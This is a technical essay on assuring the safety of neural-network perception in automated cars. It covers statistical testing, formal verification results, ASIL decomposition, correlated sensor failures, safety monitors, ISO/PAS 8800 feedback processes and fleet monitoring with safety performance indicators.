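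Teams must therefore choose which combinations to test, and the grid contains only factors that somebody listed. Reflections that produce ghost images, for example, are not on the list of 30. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two complementary measures of coverage. The first is how much of the operational design domain the recorded scenarios cover. The second is how much of the recorded driving fits the team's catalogue of scenarios, so a low value means the catalogue is incomplete. Neither measure can reveal a situation that is missing from both the recordings and the catalogue. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), written with Wayve, accepts that the operational domain is too large to cover exhaustively.

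### What formal verification can prove

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which no test can do. Usually, a program takes a set of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and calculates upper and lower bounds on the values in each layer of the network. If the bounds on the output rule out a wrong answer, the program has proved that the network gives no wrong answer for any input in the set. If the bounds are too wide, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again until it finds a proof, finds an input that produces a wrong answer, or runs out of time.

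Researchers compare such programs in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Its results on several vision models were these:

| Model | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
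| Object detector for images of 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor object classifiers with a moving camera | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The VGG16 result shows that a network's size alone no longer rules out a proof, although some of the VGG16 properties let only one pixel vary. The object detector is closest to a car's perception. For 66 images, the program proved that at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence under any small disturbance. But the detector is a much reduced version of YOLOv2, an older relative of SMIRK's network, and a full HD camera image has about 770 times as many pixels as the detector's input.

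Nearly all of these proofs cover only images very close to one given image, which is a more important limitation than image size. In the indoor benchmark, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. A detector proven stable around each of 66 photographs can still miss a pedestrian in another photograph.

The competition also includes networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. They have only five inputs, all physical quantities such as distances and speeds, so a property can cover a whole region of flight conditions. The winner proved or disproved all 186 properties. For a camera, however, nobody can describe "all images with a pedestrian" as a range of pixel values.

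A network can be trained so that proofs of its stability succeed, but this can reduce its accuracy. One classifier for small photographs, trained to withstand changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255, was right on 83.5% of test images and provably stable on 66.0%. A version trained for changes of 8 levels was right on 57.2% and provably stable on 35.5%.

The verification programs can be wrong too. Eight of the 13 entrants, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that other software can check, which would make the results far more useful in a safety argument. For now, verification is a good way to find weaknesses, as the 36 refuted traffic-sign properties show, and to establish a few exact properties, but it cannot replace the count of encounters.

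### Changes in the world and in the network

A test result can stop being valid even if the network hasn't changed. The traffic-sign classifiers in the competition were trained on German photographs. One of them recognised 96.5% of German signs but only 88.2% of Belgian and 81.5% of Chinese ones, although the researchers had removed sign types with no German equivalent. A car's inputs change suddenly in this way when it crosses a border. They change more slowly as new vehicle shapes, road markings and clothing fashions appear, lenses age and camera mounts loosen.

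A small change in what a car encounters can greatly increase how often its detector fails. Suppose tests have shown that a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000. A new kind of scooter then becomes popular. Its riders make up 1% of encounters and the detector misses a fifth of them, so the overall miss rate rises to about 3 in 1,000. The original test was correct, but the assumption it confirmed is now false, and the company will learn this only if it monitors its cars in the field.

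Retraining the network on pictures of scooter riders is the natural response, but the team must then confirm all its earlier assumptions again, because all detections share the same parameters. Engineers who replace a brake pad can usually argue that the steering has not changed, but the team can't argue the same about the retrained network's ability to recognise wheelchair users.

Teams can retest with less work by running the new version on recorded encounters, as long as the cameras stay the same. But a test set becomes less reliable with reuse. Suppose a team tries 20 retrained candidates, all with a failure rate exactly at the limit. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Doubling the number of encounters, from 2,995 to 5,989 for a limit of one failure in 1,000, brings this back to 5%. That correction fails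 if developers also use the test failures to choose new training images, because this fits the network to the test set.

Extrapolating from the faults developers have already removed is an unreliable way to estimate a new version's failure probability. Butler and Finelli examined models that do this. In one program, the failure probability per input was 98% after researchers had corrected one bug and 0.08% after they had corrected six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation is even less reliable for a detector, because retraining can also introduce new faults.

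### When the numbers come within reach

The best reply to doubts about testing is that a team can set a modest requirement, restrict the car to a narrow operational design domain and release it in stages, instead of proving the detector almost perfect. BMW's first Level 3 system, for example, drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

The BMW framework uses a lane-keeping system with an attentive driver as a simple case where a modest requirement is enough. A limiter on the steering prevents violent swerves, and the driver corrects other steering errors, so one failure in 1,000 hours may be acceptable. Confirming this rate takes 2,996 hours of driving without a failure. Twenty test cars driving eight hours a day could complete this testing in 19 days.

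Without a driver, the result depends on how often the car meets a dangerous situation and how often a failure kills someone. The tolerable failure rate per encounter is

p = accepted deaths per hour / (encounters per hour × share of failures that kill).

In the framework's example of a partly blocked lane, the acceptable rate is one death per billion hours. The first row below uses the example's figures, and the other rows change them one at a time to illustrative values.

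| Situation | Tolerable failure rate | Failure-free encounters | Hours of ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blocked lane every 50 hours; 1 failure in 10 kills | 5 in 10 million | 6 million | 300 million |
| Only every 500 hours | 5 in 1 million | 600,000 | 300 million |
| Also at low speed; 1 failure in 1,000 kills | 5 in 10,000 | 6,000 | 3 million |
| Also with a driver who averts 99 of 100 crashes | 5 in 100 | 59 | 30,000 |

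If the car avoids dangerous situations so that it meets them a tenth as often, the team has to test fewer encounters, but it needs just as many hours of ordinary driving to collect them. Avoidance therefore reduces testing only if the team can stage the encounters. Staging 6,000 at 100 a day takes two months, which is feasible, although a foam dummy on a test track only partly represents real traffic. Lowering the car's speed reduces both the number of encounters and the hours of driving needed, because each failure does less harm.

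Premise 4 therefore holds for requirements down to perhaps one failure in 10,000 encounters, if the domain is narrow enough to sample well and the network stays unchanged. It does not hold for the first row of the table. Moving from the first row to the third or fourth also replaces an assumption about the detector with assumptions about low-speed injuries and about drivers. An assumption that the operator is attentive can fail badly, as it did in the Tempe crash.

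Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for shortening road tests and found that each had gaps and none could fully replace driving on real roads. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, which suggests that a Level 3 system needs about as much test driving as current Level 2 systems. That amount of driving is affordable, but deriving the test distance for higher levels of automation the same way as for Level 2 produces infeasible targets.

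Staged release uses the first customers' cars to collect more encounters. Suppose a team has shown that its detector fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters and wants to show that it fails in fewer than one in 10,000. It needs about 30,000 more encounters. If the true rate is just below the first limit, the detector will fail about 30 times during this stage, and something else has to prevent harm each time. Each later stage that tightens the limit tenfold will also bring about 30 failures if the true rate is just below the previous limit.

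The network also has to stay the same throughout a stage. If each car meets one relevant pedestrian a day, 1,000 cars complete the 30,000 encounters in a month. With 100 cars it takes ten months, and a company that retrains every few weeks will have replaced the network several times by then.

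## Redundancy, monitors and the assumption of independence

Tests can confirm a miss rate of perhaps one in 10,000 encounters, but the earlier example of a partly blocked lane requires a rate 200 times lower. Premise 5 of the argument for "yes" is that other elements of the vehicle can meet the safety requirement when engineers cannot confirm an assumption about the detector. That element is usually a second channel that looks for the same objects or a monitor that checks the detector, and either one helps only if it works when the detector fails.

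### ASIL decomposition

Sharing a requirement in this way is called ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262 (2018, Part 9, clause 5). If QM counts as 0 and levels A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels of the two parts must add up to the original level. An ASIL D requirement can become two requirements at ASIL B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM. Engineers keep the original level in brackets, so each half of an ASIL D requirement split into two Bs is written "ASIL B(D)".

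The two elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must meet the original requirement by itself. Engineers support the claim of independence with a dependent-failure analysis under clause 7. They look for common causes, such as a shared power supply whose loss disables both elements, and for cascading failures, in which one element's failure makes the other fail.

Suppose a driverless car must not hit pedestrians, and the hazard analysis rates this goal ASIL D. The architects draw a learned camera detector and, beside it, a lidar monitor that can stop the car. If they assign ASIL D to the monitor, the detector is left with only QM(D). At this point nobody has built either element. The detector's light requirement depends entirely on two preliminary architectural assumptions: that the elements fail independently and that the monitor is good enough alone. (A QM rating does not make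 a perception component harmless, as the Qualcomm example of the motorway function showed.)

Schorn (2021), in *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs*, worked through such a concept phase for the central computer of an automated car. The hazard analysis required ASIL D for functions including object detection, but the processors powerful enough to run them reached only ASIL B. Schorn therefore duplicated object detection and gave each copy ASIL B(D). The design assumes two diverse, independent versions of the software, although Schorn notes that even separate development teams may not be enough to avoid common failures. The design's list of software faults includes incorrect output only where the component receiving it can detect the error. The list therefore omits a learned detector's most dangerous error, a missed pedestrian, because a planner cannot detect that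 a pedestrian is missing from the objects it receives.

BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* interprets the same clause more strictly. A perception channel that sometimes misses objects does not meet the original requirement by itself, so it must keep the original ASIL even in a redundant design. The framework treats this as a limitation of ISO 26262, since redundancy does stop a software or hardware error in one channel from reaching the brakes. It suggests that a revised standard could allow a numerical analysis instead. The strict interpretation seems right for the current text, and it means that architects can give a detector a lower ASIL only if the other channel would keep the car safe by itself.

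### What a small correlation costs

Suppose two channels each miss a share p of objects, and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for identical ones. The share of objects that both miss is

p² + r · p(1 − p).

For channels that each miss 1% of objects, this gives:

| Correlation r | Both channels miss | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
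| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 900 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 1 in 250 | 41% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 140 | 70% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.1, which would count as weak in most fields, makes joint misses here eleven times as frequent as they would be if misses were independent. This factor grows as misses become rarer, because p² shrinks much faster than r · p.

Redundancy is attractive largely because it reduces the amount of testing needed. In a simplified example in the BMW framework, a car brakes if at least two of its camera, radar and lidar channels detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, one channel misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. If their misses are independent, the estimated failure probability of the combined system is 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the system as a single unit would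 take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

The blocked-lane example allows five failures in ten million encounters. If the channels miss obstacles independently and the car uses the same two-out-of-three vote, each channel can miss about one obstacle in 2,450, a rate that a team can test. But if the misses of each pair of channels have a correlation of just 0.01, the car fails at least eight times as often as the limit allows, even though every channel has passed its own test.

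### Measured correlations

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, measured the correlation between the errors of pairs of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.74, and using different architectures or starting values hardly changed it. Training the networks on separate sets of images lowered it to between 0.57 and 0.66.

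Giving the networks different inputs reduced the correlation more. When five networks each received a view of a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. Another method penalised networks during training for making the same mistakes. For two networks classifying letters, a very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but cut their average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

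These are toy tasks, and Gottschalk and colleagues say the results do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) later used real sensor data in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same recorded drives and noted whether each detector found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The correlations below are calculated from their published shares.

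| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The two sensors complement each other. The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, which are large enough to return plenty of laser light. But at every distance, both detectors missed the same objects more often than they would if their misses were independent.

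The miss rates are high because the count includes distant and partly hidden objects that a car may not need to react to. A correlation measured at such rates may not hold for a system that misses 1% of relevant objects. If the lowest correlation in the table, 0.16, did hold, both channels would miss about one object in 600, rather than the one in 10,000 expected if they failed independently. The study also left out weather and lighting, two of the most likely reasons for a camera and a lidar to fail together.

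### Causes that a block diagram does not show

Weather can make misses dependent even if the channels have nothing in common. Suppose each channel misses 0.5% of objects in good weather and 25% in heavy rain, and heavy rain accounts for 2% of encounters. Each channel then misses about 1% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both channels miss the same object about once in every 800 objects, because most joint misses happen in heavy rain. The BMW framework adds that rain also makes the road slippery, so the car detects obstacles later just when it needs more room to stop.

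A block diagram of this system would show a camera and a lidar, two networks and perhaps two power supplies, with no line between the channels. It would not show that rain can affect both sensors or that both networks learned from the same labels. A mistake in those labels would reach both networks, and a test that used the same labels would count both wrong answers as correct.

In the experiment with small networks, the training images affected the shared errors, but an extra layer in one network did not. An architecture diagram can therefore be misleading, because it shows the extra layer, which an engineer might record as diversity, but not the training images.

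Dependent-failure analysis works in conventional electronics because engineers can trace a coupling, such as a shared voltage regulator in the circuit diagram or a shared library in the source code, and then separate the two elements. With two trained networks, they can list shared data, labels, tools and weather, but they can't determine from the parameters whether both networks have learned the same shortcut. For instance, both may depend on people being upright and so miss someone lying on the road. Engineers would discover this only if they tested the networks with a person lying on the road.

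Teams can reduce the dependence between channels without knowing how each one works internally. Under the BMW framework, they train the radar, lidar and camera channels on separate data, check the training tools for errors that could affect all three, and estimate each channel's performance separately for each hazardous scenario. The last step matters because radar and lidar software both sometimes have difficulty distinguishing stationary objects from the background. In a scenario that always involves a stationary car, each channel's measured miss rate already includes the effect of that shared weakness. However, the method addresses only influences that the engineers have identified.

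The remaining option is to measure the correlation, but this removes most of the saving in test encounters. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many encounters it takes to show that a correlation is small enough. For two channels that each miss 1%, the correlation has to be around 0.01 or less. By their formula, showing this takes about 27,000 encounters even if the true correlation is zero. Testing directly that both channels together miss no more than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

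Some newer designs are described as redundant although their channels merge early. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke et al., 2026) proposes separate networks for each sensor that feed one shared internal representation, and compares this with ASIL decomposition. In the paper's implementation, software converts the lidar points into a depth map, aligns it with the camera image and passes the combined data to a single network. An error in the alignment or in that network would affect the information from both sensors. The paper leaves the verification of independence to future work, but without it the comparison with decomposition has little support.

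### Safety supervisors

Architects can pair a complex system with a simpler one that supervises it, instead of duplicating the complex system. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang, Mohan and colleagues, 2018) describes such an architecture. A nominal channel drives the vehicle. If the supervisor finds a critical error in that channel, it takes control and carries out a short manoeuvre, such as stopping at the side of the road.

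Törngren and colleagues argue against simply duplicating the nominal channel. Engineers would still have to show that each copy is safe, the copies could fail from a common cause, and the car would need a way to choose between them if their outputs differed. The researchers want the supervisor to be predictable and transparent, which favours algorithms based on physical models over learned ones. The supervisor needs fewer capabilities because it only has to drive for a short time.

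The supervisor checks internal conditions, which concern the health of the nominal channel, and external conditions, which concern the traffic situation. Internal checks look for problems such as reported errors or a gap between the planned path and the path the car follows. External checks include whether the car is too close to the vehicle ahead. The nominal channel sends the supervisor its list of nearby objects, but any check based on that list would miss a pedestrian who isn't on it. Törngren and colleagues therefore give the supervisor its own independent sensors and a simplified model of the surroundings.

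The architecture assigns both channels to detect hardware faults and programming errors in the nominal channel. It does not fully cover performance limits and common-cause faults, the two problems against which a learned detector most needs protection. For limits in the nominal channel's performance, such as a missed object, the paper marks the division of responsibility as needing further investigation. Neither channel is assigned to detect common-cause faults while the car is driving, so avoiding them depends on good design practice.

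### The FAME monitor

A lighter kind of monitor has no sensors of its own and only checks whether the detector's output obeys certain rules. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents one called the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME). Engineers write a safety rule in a formal language for signals that change over time, and a program turns the rule into monitoring code. Yang and Wang tested FAME in a driving simulator with YOLOv4, an image-based object detector. The rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

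The experiment had 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. In the difficult scenarios the detector failed 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures, or 93.5%. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios and used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

In one failure that the monitor caught, glare made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor flagged this because the detector had already reported the person, who then disappeared from its output without leaving the area. In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The monitor's rule applied only to objects classified as pedestrians, so it was never triggered.

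Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose an additional rule that the detector must not classify an actual pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can evaluate that rule because it has the true class of every object. A car on the road can't, because it relies on the detector for that information. The same problem would arise if the detector missed a pedestrian entirely.

The 93.5% detection rate comes from only 31 failures, so the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 79% to 99%. The researchers counted failures against the same requirement that they had built into the monitor, so the figure provides little evidence about other kinds of dangerous errors. If that rate did hold in traffic, the monitor would reduce undetected failures by a factor of about 15, which is useful but well short of the factor of 200 between what tests can confirm and what the blocked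 lane requires.

Yang and Wang suggest that a detector for an ASIL D function could be paired with a monitor verified to a lower level, such as ASIL B. Under the decomposition rules, the detector would then be rated ASIL B(D), not QM, and the monitor would have to meet the original requirement by itself, which it cannot do if its only input is the detector's output.

### Checking for free space

An effective monitor therefore needs its own view of the surroundings, which seems to raise the original difficulty again. If a second learned detector provides that view, engineers must specify and verify a requirement for that detector too.

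Supporters of monitors can reply that a monitor has an easier task than the system it checks. To stop a car from hitting things, it only has to detect whether something solid is in the car's path, whether that is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a statue. Engineers can also specify this task in physical terms, for instance as detecting any object more than 20 centimetres high in a strip as wide as the car and as long as its stopping distance. No such specification exists for "pedestrian". Because a lidar measures distances directly, conventional code that reviewers can read could handle much of this detection. Some carmakers similarly run a conventional system beside an end-to-end one.

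This is the most convincing case for premise 5, because it replaces a task that requires a trained network with one that is mostly geometric. It also makes shared training errors less likely, since the monitor may need no training. It does not remove physical causes of shared errors, such as fog or a black surface that absorbs laser light.

Törngren and colleagues expected simpler, more defensive perception to make up for some of the nominal channel's limits, but warned that false alarms from this perception could create new hazards. A check that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If one in a million is a false alarm, the car brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. Designers can require several detections in a row before braking, but at 15 m/s each additional tenth of a second adds 1.5 metres to the stopping distance. Spray, exhaust fumes or a low bridge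 may also appear as an obstacle many times in a row, so this requirement may not filter them out.

In the BMW framework's example, a "comfort channel" handles normal driving, and a separate safety mechanism brakes only when the comfort channel does not respond sufficiently. The safety mechanism uses simple rules for distance and voting. But each of its three sensor channels uses neural networks to track objects, so the reliability of the vote still depends on how independent those networks are.

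A check for free space also reacts late to people who are about to enter the car's path. In the Tempe crash, the system first registered the woman as partly in the car's way 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 30 metres from her. A monitor that checked only the car's path would probably have made the impact less severe but not prevented it. To brake earlier, it would have had to predict that she would keep walking, which requires tracking and some assumptions about how people move.

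In other hazards, nothing blocks the car's path at first. If a detector misses a stop sign, the road ahead may be clear until another car crosses it. A map of stop signs would give the car information that does not depend on its camera, but only about signs that were there when someone last updated the map.

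## Revising assumptions when the component falls short

Some false assumptions will get past the tests, second sensors and monitors. Premise 6 of the argument for "yes" is that the people responsible then discover and correct the assumption in time to prevent harm. ISO 26262's concept phase contributes little to this, since it normally ends before anyone has trained the detector. ISO/PAS 8800 has a procedure for finding and correcting such assumptions, both during development and after the car goes on sale.

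### Reporting a shortfall upward

Hawkins lists what ISO/PAS 8800 requires. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. The engineers of the encompassing system allocate safety requirements to the AI system and define its input space. The input space covers the surroundings, such as roads and weather, and the data format, such as image size and resolution.
2. The AI team refines the requirements and the input space.
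3. The team traces each refined requirement to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency.
4. The team builds the AI system and tests it against the refined requirements.
5. If the AI system does not fully meet them, or meets them in only part of the input space, the team reports this to the engineers of the encompassing system.
6. After integration, the engineers check that the AI system fulfils the requirements allocated in step 1.

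Step 3 lets anyone who revises the figure for a car's braking find the detector requirements that depend on it, but this works only for written assumptions. The requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames protects the car only if the misses are spread over many signs, which the derivation doesn't state. Tracing the requirement would lead to the car's speed, braking and frame rate, but not to the assumption about how misses are spread, which is the weakest one.

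*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) mentions several problems that can cause the reports in step 5: a lack of suitable data, poor performance in new conditions, and too little evidence that the system complies. A detector that is good enough may therefore still go back to the vehicle engineers because nobody can prove that it is. This will happen often if the vehicle needs a failure rate far below the one in 10,000 that tests can confirm.

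ISO 26262's concept phase and ATRIUM, the Scania process for tracking assumptions, handle revisions differently:

| | ISO 26262 concept phase | ISO/PAS 8800 | ATRIUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of a requirement | A safety goal and the assumed architecture | Any of the sources in step 3 | A design goal for one element and one way it can fail |
| What prompts a revision | A change request | An unmet requirement, or a part of the input space where it fails | A specialist's answer that contradicts an assumption |
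| What happens next | Analysis, a documented decision and a record of the changes | A report to the engineers of the encompassing system | Architects reanalyse everything linked to the assumption |

In the concept phase, a correction depends on somebody noticing a problem and requesting a change. ISO/PAS 8800 requires shortfalls to be reported and treats them as a normal part of development. It also allows for an assumption that holds in light fog but not in heavy fog, whereas ATRIUM marks each assumption as either valid or invalid.

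However, the engineers who receive a report still have to work out which of their decisions relied on the detector. ATRIUM's links are designed for this, so a team would benefit from using both.

### A detector that fails in heavy fog

Suppose a driverless car travels at up to 50 km/h. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 3 m/s², it needs 46 metres to stop. The engineers therefore require its camera detector to confirm any pedestrian in the lane from at least 46 metres away, in all weather. Tests then show that in heavy fog the detector confirms pedestrians only at 25 metres. If nothing changes, a car travelling at 50 km/h in such fog will still be moving at about 40 km/h when it hits a pedestrian standing in its lane.

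The AI team has to report a shortfall in terms the vehicle engineers can use. Hawkins's stop-sign detector met its target up to a haze level of 0.5, but that number measures how strongly software altered the test images. Somebody would have to convert it into metres of visibility before it could serve as an operating limit. The engineers also need to know how much risk the shortfall adds.

Hawkins and Skoglund and colleagues between them mention most of the available remedies, which reopen different parts of the earlier work:

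| Choice | Earlier work that it reopens |
|---|---|
| Keep the car out of heavy fog | The item definition, the operating situations in the hazard analysis, and the requirements for leaving the operational design domain safely |
| Limit the speed to 30 km/h in heavy fog | The detector's 46-metre requirement, the planner's requirements, and the hazard analysis for traffic behind the car |
| Add a radar | The assumed architecture, the allocation of requirements and ASILs, and the analysis of dependent failures |
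| Retrain the detector on foggy images | The data requirements and all test results for the detector |

The safety goal of not hitting pedestrians stays the same in all four cases.

Keeping the car out of fog adds a requirement to recognise fog. Tesla's software failed at this kind of task in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed. If a learned component does this, it needs its own safety requirements, like the motorway-recognition component in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Recognising fog on arrival may also be too late. A car that enters a fog bank at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in the second it takes to react and another 32 metres while braking, so it can't stop for a pedestrian standing 30 metres inside the fog. It would have to slow down beforehand, perhaps using weather data.

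At 30 km/h the car needs 20 metres to stop, which is within the detector's 25 metres. But if a wet road reduces deceleration to 2 m/s², the car needs almost 26 metres. The lower speed therefore works only if the assumption about braking is right. A slow car in fog also endangers the traffic behind it, and the analysts have to rate this as a new hazardous event.

Fog affects radar much less than cameras. In heavy fog the radar would be the only working sensor beyond 25 metres, so it would have to meet the 46-metre requirement by itself. Radar has difficulty detecting stationary objects, so both sensors could miss a pedestrian standing still in fog.

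If retraining the detector succeeds, the vehicle doesn't have to change, but the team has to repeat its tests, and retraining can't recover detail that fog has removed from the image. Hawkins wants the detector to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, but human drivers make up for poor visibility by slowing down. A detector could match a human driver's performance and the car could still be unable to stop in time from 50 km/h.

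The team learns that the component falls short only after training, when the cameras, brakes and computers may already be settled. It will then probably prefer a speed limit or a restriction on driving in fog, because these need fewer hardware changes. It is hard to judge from published examples whether companies reliably make such revisions. Hawkins describes a single pass through the life cycle and mentions a fog restriction only as a possible outcome.

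### Estimating a battery's charge

Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a much simpler learned component, which estimates how full an electric car's battery is from voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and, in extreme cases, go into thermal runaway, a self-accelerating rise in temperature.

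One proposed design adds a conventional monitor, called a safety cage, that reads the voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. The safety cage would separate the work done under each standard, with engineers developing the monitor under ISO 26262 and the network under a process based on ISO/PAS 8800. The network is free of safety requirements only if the monitor can intervene in every type of network failure.

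The researchers assigned each countermeasure in ISO 26262's list of typical sensor faults and countermeasures to the monitor or the network, to see what remained for the network. The network still had to address several concerns, including a value stuck within the normal range, which a monitor that checks only plausibility would miss.

They then tested a published network by holding one bit of one input at 0 or 1 throughout a discharge cycle. Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. Holding bits at 0 distorted the temperature input more than the others, but these temperature faults affected the estimate least. One voltage fault had a significant effect only below about 44% charge. Even with only three inputs, the researchers could not predict how much the output would change from the size of an input error.

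The battery is still an easier case than a pedestrian detector. Its inputs are physical quantities, and a monitor can use voltage and temperature to detect danger without knowing the exact charge. No equally simple measurement would reveal a pedestrian missing from an object list. Corrections can be simpler too. If tests showed that the charge estimate could be up to five percentage points too low in cold weather, the charger could stop at an estimated 90%, and the battery would be at most 95% full. The driver would lose some range, but the architecture could stay the same.

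The experiment is a limited test of the approach. The network was trained on only six discharge cycles, and the test data did not include charging, when the most serious hazard arises. The researchers left evaluating the monitor to future work. They describe how feedback should reach the encompassing system, but they did not revise any requirement in response to their results.

### Monitoring cars on the road

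After release, the company can learn from far more driving than it could test. For this period, clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers collecting field data, evaluating the risk, choosing countermeasures and periodically re-evaluating the safety argument. If the company retrains the model, it validates and approves the new version before deploying it.

Some safety measures used during operation have to be planned before release. Hawkins's list includes a duty to specify AI safety requirements that support them. For example, if the car does not save images when the driver brakes unexpectedly, nobody can check later whether the detector missed someone.

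UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, links this monitoring to the safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The vehicle's developers have to define "safe" and show that the vehicle meets that definition. Under UL 4600, acceptability depends on the vehicle's overall risk, so developers can't consider the fog problem in isolation.

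A safety performance indicator ties a measured quantity to a claim in the safety case and sets a limit for that quantity. If the measurement exceeds the limit, the claim is in doubt and the company has to act. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), UL 4600 requires companies to use such indicators to keep validating the safety case with data from the fleet.

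Suppose the safety case claims that a detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters. If the miss rate were exactly at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each with one encounter a day, would record about three misses in 30 days. The company investigates if it counts eight or more, which would happen by chance in about 1% of such periods. If a new kind of scooter then triples the miss rate, the expected number rises to nine, and the count has about a two-in-three chance of reaching eight in the first 30 days. By then the detector will have missed about nine people, and other parts of the vehicle will have had to protect them.

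An indicator can sometimes give a warning before anyone is in danger. Uber could have counted how often its software reclassified objects on ordinary drives, which might have shown that this was common. But somebody would first have had to recognise the assumption that reclassification was rare and include it in the safety case.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* discusses this problem in general terms, including whether a chosen set of indicators covers the safety case sufficiently and how a company could show that the set prevents the safety case from becoming invalid. It presents the argument for relying on indicators, then objections that could defeat it. Companies need this scrutiny because a fleet can stay within every limit while an assumption that no indicator tracks is false.

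### Assumptions that fail without leaving a record

A company can count a miss only if something else reveals it. In a car with two sensors, an obvious indicator is how often one detects a pedestrian that the other misses. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians, with a correlation of 0.1 between their misses. In a million encounters, each sensor misses about 8,900 people whom the other detects, and these disagreements appear in the log. Both sensors miss another 1,090 people, who do not appear in the log. If the company assumed that misses were independent, it would estimate from the disagreements that both sensors had missed only about 80 people.

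Most of those people may come to no harm, because they step back or because the car was never going to hit them. In a driverless car, the company may then never learn of the miss. Reviewers can look for such cases in random stretches of recorded driving. At a rate of 1,090 in a million, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one by checking about 2,750 encounters. For the partly blocked lane, where the tolerable rate is five failures in ten million, they would need to check about six million encounters to have the same chance if failures occurred at that rate.

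For rare failures, a crash may therefore be the first evidence that an assumption was false. Uber corrected its software only after the Tempe crash, and NHTSA began to investigate Tesla's system only after four crashes, too late for the people already harmed. Premise 6 is reasonable for shortfalls that appear in tests or in frequent disagreements between sensors. It is weakest for rare misses shared by every sensor, which redundancy also does not cover.

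### Standards under revision

ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. ISO's draft *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* covers change management, among other processes. Its 12-week ballot opened on 14 October 2026 and should end in early January 2027. The ballot on Part 10 opened the same day. BSI's committee page *AUE/32/1* lists Parts 7, 8 and 9 as open for public comment from that date.

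Published timelines for the whole edition conflict. The certification company UL Solutions predicted a 2027 release in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024). The consultancy Omnex, in *Automotive Standards Update*, expects the ballot draft in the last quarter of 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. The October ballots began about a year before Omnex's date for that stage, so its schedule is evidently out of date for those parts. Publication in 2027 is therefore plausible, but the ballot entries give no publication date.

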